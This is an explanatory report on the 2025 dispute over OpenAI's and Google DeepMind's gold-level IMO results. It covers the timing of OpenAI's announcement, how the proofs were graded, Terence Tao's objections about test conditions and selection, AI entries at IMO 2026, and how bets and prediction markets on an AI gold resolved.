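# The dispute over OpenAI's early IMO 2025 gold-medal announcement

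## OpenAI's announcement of 19 July 2025 and the dispute over its timing

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which school students from more than a hundred countries write proofs for six hard problems. In July 2025 two AI companies, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, each announced that a language model had solved five of that year's six. That score earns a human contestant a gold medal, and no AI system had reached it before. OpenAI announced its result on 19 July, the day the students received their medals, and graders it had chosen marked its proofs. Google DeepMind announced on 21 July, with marks from IMO coordinators. People in mathematics and AI argued about whether OpenAI had announced too soon, whether its score could be trusted, which bets on an AI gold medal should be settled, and how much the result showed about general reasoning.

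### The contest, and DeepMind's near miss in 2024

A national team has up to six members. They solve three problems in each of two four-and-a-half-hour sessions, held on consecutive days. Each problem is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42.

Australia hosted the 2025 contest on the Sunshine Coast in Queensland, with exams on 15 and 16 July. Gold required 35 points, silver 28 and bronze 19, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2025 results* (2025). Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) counted 67 gold medallists among 630 contestants, and Free Malaysia Today's *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (2025) reported five perfect scores. The top contestants' scores differed mainly on the sixth problem. Only six contestants got full marks on it and 55 more got partial marks, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in *Advanced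 version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. A student who solved the first five problems and scored nothing on the sixth had exactly enough points for gold. All three British gold medallists and both AI models reached gold this way.

Official markers called coordinators agree on each contestant's score with the contestant's team leaders, using a confidential marking scheme. Joseph Myers, one of the 91 coordinators in 2025, described the work in Andy Jiang's *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025* (2025), a thread on the public forum for Lean, a language for writing computer-checkable proofs. Leaders ask for points for anything in a script that vaguely resembles something in the scheme. Coordinators reject the doubtful claims, keep marks consistent across all the scripts, and occasionally point out a mark the leader missed.

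Myers had already marked AI solutions in 2024, when Google DeepMind's systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved problems 1, 2, 4 and 6. Scientific American reported that he and the mathematician Timothy Gowers gave them 28 points under the criteria for human contestants. Gold that year required 29. The systems worked under much easier conditions than students did. People first translated the problems by hand into formal mathematical language, and the systems then solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days over the others. AlphaProof's answers were formal proofs in Lean. AlphaGeometry 2 used its own semi-formal language, and Myers later classed its geometry solution as informal because checking it depended partly on diagrams. Both 2025 models wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical prose rather than a formal language.

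### The order of events

Much of the chronology of summer 2025 comes from accounts that interested parties wrote afterwards. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher on the project, described the company's contacts with the IMO in posts on X, which Willison quotes. The report of a 16 July meeting between IMO officials and AI companies comes from Mikhail Samin, an AI-safety campaigner, who cited someone involved. The times of the closing events come from the programme for the *2025 International Mathematical Olympiad Alumni Reunion*, which its organisers labelled approximate and which also swaps the Sunday and Monday after the contest.

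The time of OpenAI's announcement is much more certain. Alexander Wei, who led the project, made it in a post on X, and the ID number X gives each post encodes the time it was posted. Dividing the ID in the address of Wei's post, 1946477742855532918, by 2²² gives the number of milliseconds since X's starting point in November 2010. This puts the post at 07:50:32 UTC on 19 July, or 17:50:32 on the Sunshine Coast, which is ten hours ahead of UTC.

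| Sunshine Coast time | UTC | Event |
|---|---|---|
| About late May | About late May | The IMO emails OpenAI about a formal-proof event in Lean; OpenAI declines (Brown) |
| 15–16 July | 15–16 July | Students sit the exams |
| 16 July | 16 July | IMO officials meet the AI companies that are cooperating with them (Samin) |
| 19 July, 16:00 | 06:00 | Scheduled start of the closing ceremony |
| 19 July, 17:50 | 07:50 | Wei posts OpenAI's result |
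| 19 July, 18:00 | 08:00 | Scheduled start of the closing party |
| 19 July, 21:24 | 11:24 | Myers reports the coordinators' reaction |
| 21 July | 21 July | Google DeepMind announces its result |
| 22 July, 06:49 | 21 July, 20:49 | Brown posts about the Lean invitation |
| 29 July, 08:21 | 28 July, 22:21 | The AI company Harmonic is announcing its result |

### Before the ceremony or before the party

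Samin accused OpenAI of announcing before the closing ceremony, where the students receive their medals. Myers, who was there, wrote that the announcement came before the closing party, a separate event later the same day. Brown said OpenAI waited until the ceremony was over and posted at about 6pm local time.

The times fit Myers's and Brown's accounts, which are compatible, but not Samin's. For Samin to be right, the ceremony would have had to start almost two hours late. Samin's account also conflicts with the blog post *IMO 2025* (2025), in which a volunteer who helped to set and grade the problems complains that an AI company made its announcement within an hour of the students getting their medals, so the students already had them. Samin may have confused "ceremony" with "party", since the rest of the accusation follows Myers closely.

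OpenAI was therefore right about the order of events, but by a narrow margin. It posted the announcement about ten minutes before the farewell barbecue was scheduled to start.

Myers wrote that evening that the general sense of the Jury (the body of team leaders) and the coordinators was that it was "rude and inappropriate" for AI developers to announce so close to the contest, a phrase that most later coverage repeated. The coordinators generally thought companies should wait at least a week after the closing ceremony. Myers had talked at the party to Ria van Huffel, the IMO's secretary general, who was happy for Myers to pass on this general sense. Myers added that this was not a statement for the IMO or its Board, and had not managed to discuss it with the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar. The phrase is therefore one coordinator's report of a general feeling, not an IMO ruling, although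 some retellings wrongly credit it to the IMO or to Terence Tao.

A few days mattered so much to them mainly because of the attention at stake. The volunteer grader wrote that the students deserved the limelight for much longer than an hour, and that AI models got press coverage that would probably have gone to the students. The claim about press coverage is hard to test. Most countries' newspapers give the IMO little space in an ordinary year, and some of the AI stories did put the students first, as the headline in Free Malaysia Today shows.

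The same grader blamed the announcement for what happened at the celebratory dinner, where employees of another AI company brought laptops to graders and asked them to mark a model's solutions on the spot. A second coordinator, in *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator*, also saw company representatives doing this at the closing party and presumed that they wanted to publish quickly. These requests are well attested, but it is less certain that OpenAI's post caused them, because a company hoping to publish soon would have wanted graders that evening anyway.

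Myers's other reason for wanting a delay was the availability of experts. On 28 June, three weeks before the announcement, Myers predicted in Jiang's thread that AI teams in a hurry might announce while many of the people best placed to comment were busy at the IMO or travelling home from Australia. This seems to me a better argument for a delay than the students' feelings. A company that waits a week loses some publicity, but the people who know the problems best can then examine the proofs while reporters are still asking about them.

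The coordinators had another reason to be irritated with AI companies that week. Myers wrote that scrapers gathering web data for such companies had apparently overloaded the score-entry system, forcing the organisers to take down the public live scoreboard. Nobody has linked those scrapers to OpenAI.

### Did OpenAI break an agreement, ignore a request or fail to ask?

These are different accusations, and critics often ran them together.

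The case that OpenAI broke an agreement is weak. According to Samin, IMO officials and the cooperating companies agreed on 16 July that announcements should come on 28 July or later. OpenAI was not one of those companies, as far as Myers knew, and Samin's own informant said that OpenAI had "effectively ended up choosing" not to cooperate and so might not have known the ground rules. The agreement may not have been firm even for the companies that took part, since the coordinator who described the laptops wrote that no formal agreements or regulations governed AI participation. In the only undertaking on record, described by Brown, an IMO board member asked OpenAI to hold its result until after the award ceremony, and OpenAI did. Critics can fairly answer that OpenAI chose to stay outside the arrangement, but declining to join an agreement is different from breaking it.

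Whether OpenAI ignored a request it knew about is harder to settle. Samin wrote, citing a friend, that the IMO had asked AI companies to wait a week and had directly asked OpenAI not to announce straight after the contest. Brown denied this: "At no point did anyone request that we announce later than that." Brown also said that nobody else at OpenAI had been in touch with the IMO, so the answer depends on a single conversation with a board member whom Brown did not name.

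The critics' best evidence comes from Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, who referred to the IMO Board's "original request that all AI labs share their results only after" independent experts had verified them and the students had received their acclaim. If the Board addressed all the labs, OpenAI should have received the same request. But although Hassabis was in a position to know what the Board told Google, he had no obvious way of knowing what one member told Brown. Samin's informant thought OpenAI might not have known the rules, which is hard to reconcile with the claim of a direct request. On this evidence Brown's account stands, but it is a company's account of its own conduct, and the other party to the conversation has not confirmed it.

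The charge of failing to ask is stronger. OpenAI's defence is that the IMO approached it only about a contest in Lean, which it declined because it was working on reasoning in ordinary language. Brown said that the IMO never approached the company about a natural-language option. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes a thread from the day of the announcement in which Brown called the result "brand new" and said that it had surprised many researchers inside OpenAI. In May, then, the company may have had no particular reason to expect a gold-level score to announce.

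However, the option that Brown said nobody offered did exist by the time of the contest. In Alex Meiburg's *Harmonic* (2025), another Lean forum thread, Myers recalled that the chief coordinator was asking about Lean versions of the problems at the start of the IMO. A few days later it emerged that all the AI companies involved wanted the problems only in English. OpenAI had turned down the event because it used Lean, but it had in effect become the kind of event OpenAI would have wanted, and the companies still in contact with the organisers were part of it. Samin's informant expected that the IMO would have included OpenAI too if it had expressed interest in advance. Myers had also written publicly in June that developers who wanted independent marking of informal proofs should have been talking to the organisers some time ago.

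To its credit, OpenAI asked one board member, who set a minimal condition, and the company met it almost to the minute. But since it was about to publish on the day of the students' prize-giving, it could also have asked the organisers what the other labs were doing. How serious that lapse is depends on how much a company owes to a contest it never entered. I think it was discourteous, but much less serious than the breach of faith Samin described.

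DeepMind's 2024 attempt set some precedent for more restraint, though a looser one than critics tend to suggest. Oliver Nash, who had worked on that attempt, wrote in Jiang's *openai claiming gold medal results* (2025) that the team had committed to sharing nothing until the competition had finished, because the IMO is an event for children and companies should leave time to celebrate them first. OpenAI met that standard if it is read literally, but leaving time to celebrate the children would mean waiting more than an hour.

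### Why Google published on 21 July and Harmonic on 28 July

The coordinators' preferred week would have run to 26 July, and the cooperating companies had heard that the date was 28 July. *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (The Express Tribune, 2025), which carries a Reuters report, also says that the IMO asked those companies to publish on the 28th. Yet Google DeepMind published *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) on Monday 21 July, two days after the ceremony and well within the week the coordinators wanted kept clear.

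Hassabis explained that Google had held back on the Friday out of respect for the Board's original request, and added, "We've now been given permission to share our results." He did not say who gave the permission or when, and he did not mention 28 July. He described the request as having two conditions, expert verification and due acclaim for the students, and Google could regard both as met by the Monday.

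The IMO probably relaxed its date for Google once OpenAI's result had been widely reported, because holding Google to the 28th would by then have done little to protect the students. This is an inference that no IMO official has confirmed. A rumour also circulated that Google had its result ready on Friday but spent the weekend waiting for its publicity department to approve a post. Willison repeated the rumour, then withdrew it as inaccurate after Hassabis's statement. Thang Luong, who co-wrote Google's announcement, told Axios that the company had waited for the IMO to certify the result, out of respect for the students.

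Google had permission to announce, which answers the charge that it broke its word. That permission does little to address the volunteer grader's complaint that competing companies had "rushed to announce" after the first one. The grader expected more companies to do the same in the following days.

Harmonic, a start-up that builds AI for mathematics, kept to the later date, presenting gold-level results from its system Aristotle in a livestream on 28 July and publishing the proofs in Lean. Aristotle also solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth. Myers questioned the company closely on the Lean forum, then thanked it for waiting a reasonable time. The first question was whether Harmonic had given the prover the answers to problems that ask for a number or a set. Tudor, Harmonic's chief executive, replied that a separate system had proposed each answer and that the prover had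 received only the answer, not the reasoning behind it.

Forum users also found that the proofs of problems 3 and 4 depended on a Lean command called native_decide, which trusts the result of compiled code instead of having Lean's small core check every step. Kim Morrison, another forum member, reviewed those uses by hand and judged them correct. Myers maintained that a proof that needs this kind of human review is informal, whatever language it is written in.

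## How OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's proofs were graded, and Terence Tao's objection

### How the IMO marks a student's proof

Before anyone sees the contestants' scripts, the coordinators for each problem try it themselves and draft a marking scheme that awards points for particular steps towards a proof. The Jury then approves the scheme. Evan Chen, an American olympiad coach who marked problem 3 in 2025, described the job in *IMO 2024 and 2025* (2025), published under the blog name vEnhance. For the problem Chen marked in 2024, the first draft of the scheme took most of a day, and most scripts earned 0, 1 or 7 points.

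After the exam, coordinators and team leaders read the scripts separately and then meet. Under the IMO's *Regulations* (2025), two coordinators and a team's leader and deputy leader agree on a whole-number score from 0 to 7 for each solution. If they cannot agree, they take the dispute to the problem captain, who heads the marking of that problem, then to the chief coordinator, and then to the Jury, whose decision is final. The 2025 marking scheme for problem 3 was so strict that vEnhance several times had to fetch the problem captain to confirm it to a leader.

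An AI company cannot easily reproduce official IMO grading on its own. The marking schemes are confidential, and a coordinator who has read a hundred attempts at one problem knows how much detail the other contestants gave. The difference matters most for proofs with gaps, because the scheme determines how many points a proof loses for a missing case. A complete and correct proof earns seven points under any scheme.

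### OpenAI's three medallists and Google's coordinators

Alexander Wei of OpenAI wrote that three former IMO medallists had graded each proof independently and settled the scores by unanimous agreement. Wei did not name them or say whether they worked for OpenAI. In Jiang's thread, Myers doubted that any of the coordinators had assessed OpenAI's proofs, so the medallists presumably worked without the official marking schemes.

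OpenAI claimed full marks on five problems and offered no solution to the sixth, so there was no partial credit to argue over. But if a strict coordinator had taken one point off any of the five proofs, OpenAI's score would have dropped to silver.

OpenAI published the proofs, so anyone could look for that missing point. The proofs are terse and strangely written. One poster in Jiang's thread could not follow them and worried that the score would depend "on how charitable the grader is", while Jiang skimmed them and found the mathematics clear. People in the thread complained about readability, but nobody pointed to an error. Publication probably added more to the score's credibility than the choice of graders did, because thousands of former contestants can check an IMO proof, and some were annoyed enough with OpenAI to look for errors.

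Google DeepMind also published its proofs, and its markers were better placed to judge them. In Google's announcement, Luong and Lockhart wrote that IMO coordinators had graded the proofs by the same criteria as students' work. They quoted the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, who confirmed the 35 points and said that the graders had found the solutions clear, precise and mostly easy to follow. The public knew that Timothy Gowers and Myers had marked DeepMind's proofs in 2024, but in 2025 Google did not name the coordinators, say how many had read each proof, or say whether anyone had argued the model's case as a team leader would.

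### The dispute over the word "official"

Two people who had marked scripts in Australia objected to this kind of claim. *IMO 2025*, by a volunteer grader, called claims that AI solutions had been "officially graded" "misrepresentations at best". The volunteer saw consulting a couple of individual graders as very different from marking through channels endorsed by everyone in charge of the problems and the coordination. The coordinator who saw company staff carrying laptops around the closing party objected that marking on the spot leaves out the confidential scheme, the leaders' arguments and the discussion among coordinators that keeps marks consistent. The coordinator also pointed out that the IMO publishes a student's mark even when it is zero.

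Neither of them named Google, but the volunteer probably had Google in mind when attacking the phrase "officially graded". The phrase appears in Google's announcement and in a post by Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, and the volunteer was writing after OpenAI's competitors had begun to publish.

It is less clear who owned the laptops. The volunteer attributed them to "another AI company", which rules out OpenAI but doesn't single out Google, since Luong and Lockhart described Google as one of a "cohort" of companies whose results the coordinators graded. Some evidence suggests that Google did not need marks that evening. In Jiang's thread, Junyan Xu translated a screenshot of a Chinese chat in which someone asks whether DeepMind also has gold and is told yes. The ID of the X post with the screenshot dates it to 08:25 Sunshine Coast time on 19 July, more than nine hours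 before the party. Hassabis's explanation of why Google had not announced on Friday, 18 July, also suggests that it had a result by then. But the chat is only a rumour, and Google's staff could have wanted second opinions, so the laptops may still have been theirs.

Dolinar's confirmation rebuts the most damaging reading of the volunteer's complaint, that Google had presented a private chat with a few graders as the IMO's verdict, but it does not show that the proofs went through ordinary coordination. The IMO's regulations contain no procedure for AI entries, so "official" had no agreed meaning here.

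Dolinar had set out the limits of any such endorsement in the IMO's closing-day statement, which Xu also posted. The statement mentions an event "later this morning", so the IMO evidently wrote it before OpenAI's announcement that afternoon. Its caution applied to all the companies, including those that cooperated. Dolinar said that the organisers "cannot validate the methods" behind the AI solutions. They had no way to confirm how much computing power a model had used, whether people had helped it, or whether anyone could reproduce its results. The IMO could say only that a correct proof is valid, whoever or whatever produced it. Google acknowledged in a footnote that the IMO's review did not cover its system, its processes or the underlying model.

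A certificate of this kind therefore covers only the text of the proofs, not how many attempts the model made, what they cost, what the prompt contained, whether anyone intervened, or whether the same model would succeed again.

### Tao's seven changes to the exam

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and a former IMO gold medallist, based an argument on those gaps in a series of Mastodon posts. He objected to treating AI capability as a single quantity, with a given task either within reach or not. In his view, capability varies by several orders of magnitude, depending on the resources and help a tool gets and on how people report its results.

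To illustrate this, Tao imagined an IMO team leader who changes the exam's format in various ways, while the students still produce every solution themselves. A team that might not always reach bronze under normal conditions could reliably reach gold under some of these changes. The table compares Tao's changes with what Wei and Noam Brown wrote about OpenAI's model and what Luong and Lockhart wrote about Google's.

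| Tao's change | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Students get days per problem, or a machine that fits months of thought into the session | Kept to two 4.5-hour sessions; did not disclose computing power | Kept to 4.5 hours; did not disclose computing power |
| The leader rewrites the problems in an easier format | Denied | Denied |
| Students use calculators, algebra software, proof assistants, textbooks or the internet | Denied | Disclosed a curated corpus of solutions; did not mention other tools |
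| The six students work together and share partial progress | Left open | Disclosed "parallel thinking", which explores and combines several solutions |
| The leader suggests promising approaches and steers students away from dead ends | Said it followed the contestants' rules; did not publish its prompts | Disclosed general hints and tips; did not discuss intervention |
| The leader submits only the best of six solutions | Left open | Left open, apart from parallel thinking |
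| The leader withdraws the team silently if it does badly | Left open | Left open |

The time machine stands for computing power. A model can finish within four and a half hours while doing far more work than a person could in that time, for instance by running many lines of reasoning at once. Both companies reported the clock time, but outsiders can infer little from it about how much work the models did.

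Tao concluded that people should be wary of simple comparisons between AI models, or between models and students, unless someone other than the competing teams had chosen the test method. He also declined to comment on any self-reported competition result whose method the developer had not disclosed in advance. In a later edit, he added that his remarks were not about any single result.

Many readers took Tao's comments as a reply to OpenAI anyway, because of the timing. His policy certainly excluded OpenAI's result. Google's case is less clear. Coordinators marked its proofs, so the score was not self-reported, but Google disclosed the hints and the corpus only when it announced the result.

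### How much selection and silence can raise a score

Suppose a solver has a 30% chance of proving each of five problems and gets no points for a failed attempt. The chance of proving all five in a single try is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. The solver would average 10.5 points, well short of the 19 needed for bronze.

If the solver instead makes six independent attempts at each problem and a perfect judge picks the best one to submit, the chance that all six fail is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. The solver therefore solves each problem about 88% of the time, and its chance of solving all five rises to 0.88235⁵, or about 53%. This makes gold about 220 times as likely, although the solver is no better at mathematics.

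The 53% figure depends heavily on both assumptions. If the attempts all fail for the same reason, the five extra attempts add nothing and the figure falls back towards 0.24%. If the judge picks out a correct proof only 80% of the time when there is one, the figure falls to about 18%.

In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed*, Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, described how AI models often use best-of-n selection, in which several answers are generated and only the best is submitted. She compared this to several students working independently and then handing in only their best solution, and thought human scores would probably rise under the same arrangement. OpenAI and Google have not said whether they chose among finished proofs.

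It also matters whether the AI or a person chooses which proof to submit, because recognizing a correct proof is part of mathematical ability, and a person who does it is helping the AI. On 28 June 2025, before the contest, Myers proposed a protocol in Jiang's thread for marking AI proofs written in ordinary prose. Coordinators who had marked the students' work on the same problems would also mark the AI's. If the AI made several attempts, it would have to decide for itself which ones deserved attention, within a length limit like a human's. Myers wanted to rule out an AI producing 100 attempts and people selecting the best.

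Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, agreed the same day and added that nobody knew which companies would enter, or which would keep quiet if they did badly. He was "a bit nervous about possible chaos which might unfold in July". Patrick Massot, another forum member, had heard that DeepMind's AlphaProof team did not want to compete because a gold would surprise nobody and anything less would look like a failure. Massot's account is second-hand, and he allowed that the team might be bluffing, but it explains well why a company might stay out.

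Published scores can mislead even when they are all correct, if laboratories that do badly stay silent. If ten laboratories each have a 10% chance of gold and only the winners publish, the public will hear of at least one gold 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). But in 2025, OpenAI, Google and Harmonic all announced gold-level scores. Under the same assumptions, three or more golds would occur only about 7% of the time, so luck and selective publication alone are a poor explanation for the 2025 results.

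Some observers replied to Tao that the conditions matter for ranking models against one another but barely change the main finding. They argued that nearly all school students would fail these problems even with extra time, teammates and several attempts. Arithmetic supports this when the number of attempts is small. A solver with a 1% chance of proving each problem per attempt, who submits the best of six attempts, would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of proving all five.

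However, a company with a data centre can make far more than six attempts. With 1,000 independent attempts per problem and perfect selection, the same solver, with a 1% chance of success per attempt, would solve all five problems more than 99.9% of the time. Outsiders cannot tell from the proofs alone whether they came from a strong solver or from a weak one with a lot of computing power and an excellent checker.

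The reply therefore holds for the limited claim that AI systems could now produce correct proofs of five new olympiad problems in ordinary prose, which DeepMind's systems had not done in 2024. Even the weak solver with the excellent checker would count as such a system if software did all the selecting. The reply does not establish that a model was as good as a gold medallist, because that depends on the conditions the companies left out. vEnhance congratulated the researchers on their progress but found medal comparisons between people and computers "more distracting than helpful".

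### AI entries at IMO 2026

When the committee of the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) discussed inviting AI companies to its own event, a member brought up the "immense backlash" at the IMO and the concern over transparency, according to the IOI's *ic 2025 jul minutes* (2025).

At the 2026 IMO in Shanghai, AI entries followed a more definite procedure. 网易 (NetEase), in *小红书大模型IMO满分夺金，第三题解法让冠军选手直呼优雅* (2026), reported that developers received each day's problems only after the students had finished, and had to submit answers as PDFs by a deadline. The models worked from the English text, and staff only kept the systems running. IMO graders from several countries then marked the answers to the official standard. AFP gave the same outline, citing one entrant, the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English), as saying that human intervention was strictly banned.

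These rules addressed several of Tao's points, since the organisers controlled when the problems were released and the answers returned, and banned human hints. But the models still did not work under the same conditions as the students. RedNote's model, dots-note-3.0, ran Python code, while students may not even bring a calculator. 机器之心 (Machine Heart), in *AI首次拿下IMO官方满分金牌，背后藏着一套自我纠错机制* (2026), reported that the model wrote several candidate proofs, looked for gaps in them, then revised and combined them, and could repeat the cycle. This resembles the teamwork and selection on Tao's list, except that the model did it without outside help and RedNote disclosed it.

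RedNote's model scored 42 out of 42, the first perfect score that IMO graders had given an AI. RedNote got this score with a branch of the model running inside purpose-built software, not with the version it released on 14 August (van Weelie, 2026, *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview*).

The IMO's general regulations and its annual regulations for 2026 do not mention AI entries or set a waiting period for announcements. The contest ended on Monday 20 July. RedNote's score was public by Wednesday, when *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Richard Chen, 2026) reported it. Huawei announced a perfect score for its system Celia the same day. If the organisers privately asked for a delay, either they asked for much less than the week the coordinators had wanted in 2025 or the companies did not comply.

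Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks. Huawei's score of 42 is less well supported than RedNote's, because AFP reported it on the company's word and did not say who had marked the proofs.

AFP also reported an informal test by Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures. Das gave the 2026 problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and wrote on LinkedIn that all four had scored 42. The test lacked the IMO's deadlines and graders, but anyone with access to the same models can repeat it, whereas outsiders could not run the unreleased models of 2025.

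## Which bets and prediction markets the result settled

People had been betting on an AI gold medal for years before OpenAI and Google announced one. Some of those bets paid out within days, while others were resolved the opposite way on the same facts because their terms were worded differently.

### The bet between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky

The best-known bet was between two AI-safety researchers, Paul Christiano (who attended the IMO in 2008) and Eliezer Yudkowsky. In November 2021 they were debating how suddenly AI would transform the world, and they wanted a question they would answer differently and could settle before the transformation came. They found few, because Yudkowsky kept naming events that seemed more likely if Christiano was right, such as the world economy doubling within four years. An AI winning gold at the IMO was one event that Yudkowsky thought more likely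 than Christiano did.

Christiano wrote up the terms of his bet with Yudkowsky in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. The AI had to meet the time limits and other conditions of the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposal for an AI that wins gold with formal proofs. Yudkowsky rejected the condition that developers release the AI as open source before the exam, but he stood by 16% for "the technical capability existing by end of 2025". Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years. Yudkowsky gave no number for that, so they had no bet on it.

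The stake was "1 bit of epistemic credit" rather than money. The credit depends on the ratio of the probabilities that the two men had given to whatever happened. Christiano emailed Yudkowsky and then treated his figure as exactly 16%, which gives:

- If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky gained log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit.
- If no AI won gold, Christiano gained log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits.

Yudkowsky's one-bit gain means that someone who had trusted the two men equally would now give his forecasts twice the weight of Christiano's. A win for Christiano would have raised his relative weight by only about 10%, because both men thought gold was unlikely. Based on his own probability estimate, each still expected a slight gain from the bet, about 0.04 bits for Christiano and 0.05 for Yudkowsky.

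One commenter thought that a doubling was far too large a reward on a question neither man had studied much, and suggested a factor of 1.05 instead. Christiano largely agreed and moved the passage about weights to a footnote.

The bit also measures only the difference between two poor forecasts. Yudkowsky won, but he had given the outcome a 16% chance. A commenter who estimated 30% in 2022, on intuition alone, would have beaten him by about 0.9 bits.

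### Applying the terms to 2025

Before the 2025 contest, Christiano explained at length how he would judge the bet, in a comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. Manifold is a site where people trade on questions with play money, and the price of a "yes" share reflects how likely traders think that outcome is. His comment settled most of the points people might otherwise have argued about in July.

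To count as gold, the AI needed enough fully correct solutions to reach the gold-medal threshold, with no partial credit. In 2025, five were enough. Christiano expected a company to grade its own proofs and would accept the company's conclusion if it looked defensible, so the dispute over OpenAI's graders had little effect on this bet.

The AI had 4.5 hours for each day's problems, and both companies said their models stayed within that time. Christiano set no limit on computing power during those hours.

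Under the bet's rule on attempts, an AI could write many candidate proofs and choose which one to submit, but a company could not make a hundred full attempts and report only the one that won gold. The bet relies on the companies to follow this rule in good faith.

The company had to have built the software and chosen its settings by 15 July. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, three people at OpenAI reached gold in a two-month sprint, which cannot have left much time to spare. Christiano had promised to give any attempt made within a week of the contest the benefit of the doubt, unless there was a clear sign that the company had adjusted its system after failing. OpenAI announced its result three days after the second exam.

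Neither company had released its model as open source, so neither would have qualified under the Grand Challenge's rules. But Yudkowsky had rejected the open-source condition in 2021, and Christiano left it out of his criteria and also accepted proofs in ordinary prose.

Yudkowsky therefore won the bet. A later commenter on Christiano's original post wrote that the Manifold market resolved to yes "with Paul confirming". This account of the concession is second-hand and does not include Christiano's reasons. Yudkowsky is not known to have commented on the outcome.

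### The hardest problem, and what Christiano had said he would conclude

Christiano's 4% forecast came out in his favour. DeepMind's systems solved problem 6, usually the hardest, in 2024, but this did not count against the forecast because problem 3 was the hardest that year under a rule Christiano had written in advance. Under that rule, the hardest problem was problem 6 unless it was geometry, or unless it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. In either case, it was problem 3.

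In 2024, problem 6 was a functional equation, which counts as algebra, and problem 3 was combinatorics, so the rule selects problem 3. DeepMind's systems did not solve it, and they worked so slowly that a solution might have exceeded the time limit anyway. In 2025, problem 6 was combinatorics, so the rule selects problem 6, which neither OpenAI's model nor Google's solved.

The exception follows from Christiano's belief that machines might solve functional equations, geometry and some inequalities by fairly mechanical methods. He doubted that they could handle improvised combinatorics. He later called this view a good match for what happened in 2024.

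His 8% for gold was harder to defend, and one commenter had explained why in 2022. The commenter, a former IMO silver medallist who had served on the jury of another olympiad, the Romanian Master of Mathematics, thought gold was much more than twice as likely as a solution to the hardest problem. The commenter's example was the 2015 exam, on which a program built for certain types of problem might have scored 35 points without being able to tackle the combinatorics in problem 6. Both 2025 models scored 35 without solving problem 6, although they were language models rather than specialised solvers of that kind.

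Christiano had also written down how a gold would change his other beliefs:

- His probability of transformative AI by 2040 (AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution) would rise from 25% to about 40%.
- His probability of a hard takeoff, in which AI races from roughly human ability to far beyond it, would rise from 30% to perhaps 50%.

The first change doubles the odds, from 1:3 to 2:3, and the second slightly more than doubles them. However, he planned a "somewhat more limited" change if AI won gold in only some of the four years and could not solve the hardest problems. AI won gold in one of the four years and did not solve the hardest problem in any of them, so by his own plan 40% and 50% are upper limits. He gave no figure for the smaller change.

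He had also warned against reading much more into the bet. It tested an intuition about a field in which he had never worked, and he thought it was weak evidence about whether AI progress would be continuous in areas where many companies compete.

### How the Manifold market changed its mind

The market where Christiano posted his criteria would resolve to yes if either he or Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Its creator therefore didn't have to judge the mathematics, but the resolution depended on two people who had described slightly different events. Christiano had written about an AI built before the IMO, and Yudkowsky about a capability that existed by the end of 2025.

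Traders argued over the gap for months. One wanted OpenAI's o3 to count if it reached gold on the 2024 problems without having seen them before. Eric Neyman, another trader, replied that an AI built after an exam could not satisfy the words "built before the IMO". Christiano agreed with Neyman and wrote on Manifold that he would now judge only by the 2025 contest. He also said he would have given a probability of about 10% instead of 8% if companies had had until the end of the year to attempt the 2025 problems.

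The market's creator confirmed on Manifold that one man's word would be enough to resolve it to yes, even if the other disagreed. A trader complained, fairly, that this tilted the market towards yes. The rule probably made no difference, because Christiano, who had bet against gold, conceded.

Manifold had also opened a version of the same question for its cash-prize currency, then closed it and resolved it as N/A on 9 December 2024. The site said that it had opened this version in haste and that the criteria were not good enough for a cash-prize market.

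In early 2022 one trader pushed the price of yes down from 58% to 40%. The price was near 70% in September 2024, after DeepMind's silver-medal result, and reached 85% early in 2025, but it was down to 45% shortly before the contest. According to a commenter in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, it was at about 40% just before Wei's post. It then jumped to 93%.

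### Why the same gold medals counted in some markets and not in others

A separate Manifold question, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, required less judgment to resolve. The AI had to solve the 2025 problems within the human time limit, without the internet and without having seen them before, and reliable publications had to report the result by 20 August. The rules allowed unlimited computing power and both formal and informal proofs. OpenAI's and Google's results, as the companies described them, meet all of these conditions. The deadline also left enough time for every company to wait the week that the coordinators wanted. In three undated snapshots from before the result, the price fell from 69% to 52% to 44% as the number of traders rose from 142 to 294.

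The real-money markets had much stricter wording. *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, a question on the betting site Polymarket, would pay out if "any AI gets a gold medal" by the end of the year, but its rules name two sources that must demonstrate the win: the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize, a competition for openly shared AI models funded by the trading firm XTX Markets. The question drew 929 traders and about $1 million in volume. In the last recorded trades, a "no" share worth a dollar sold for 99.9 cents, and a "yes" share sold for 0.1 cents. These prices imply that traders were sure neither source would recognise OpenAI's or Google's result.

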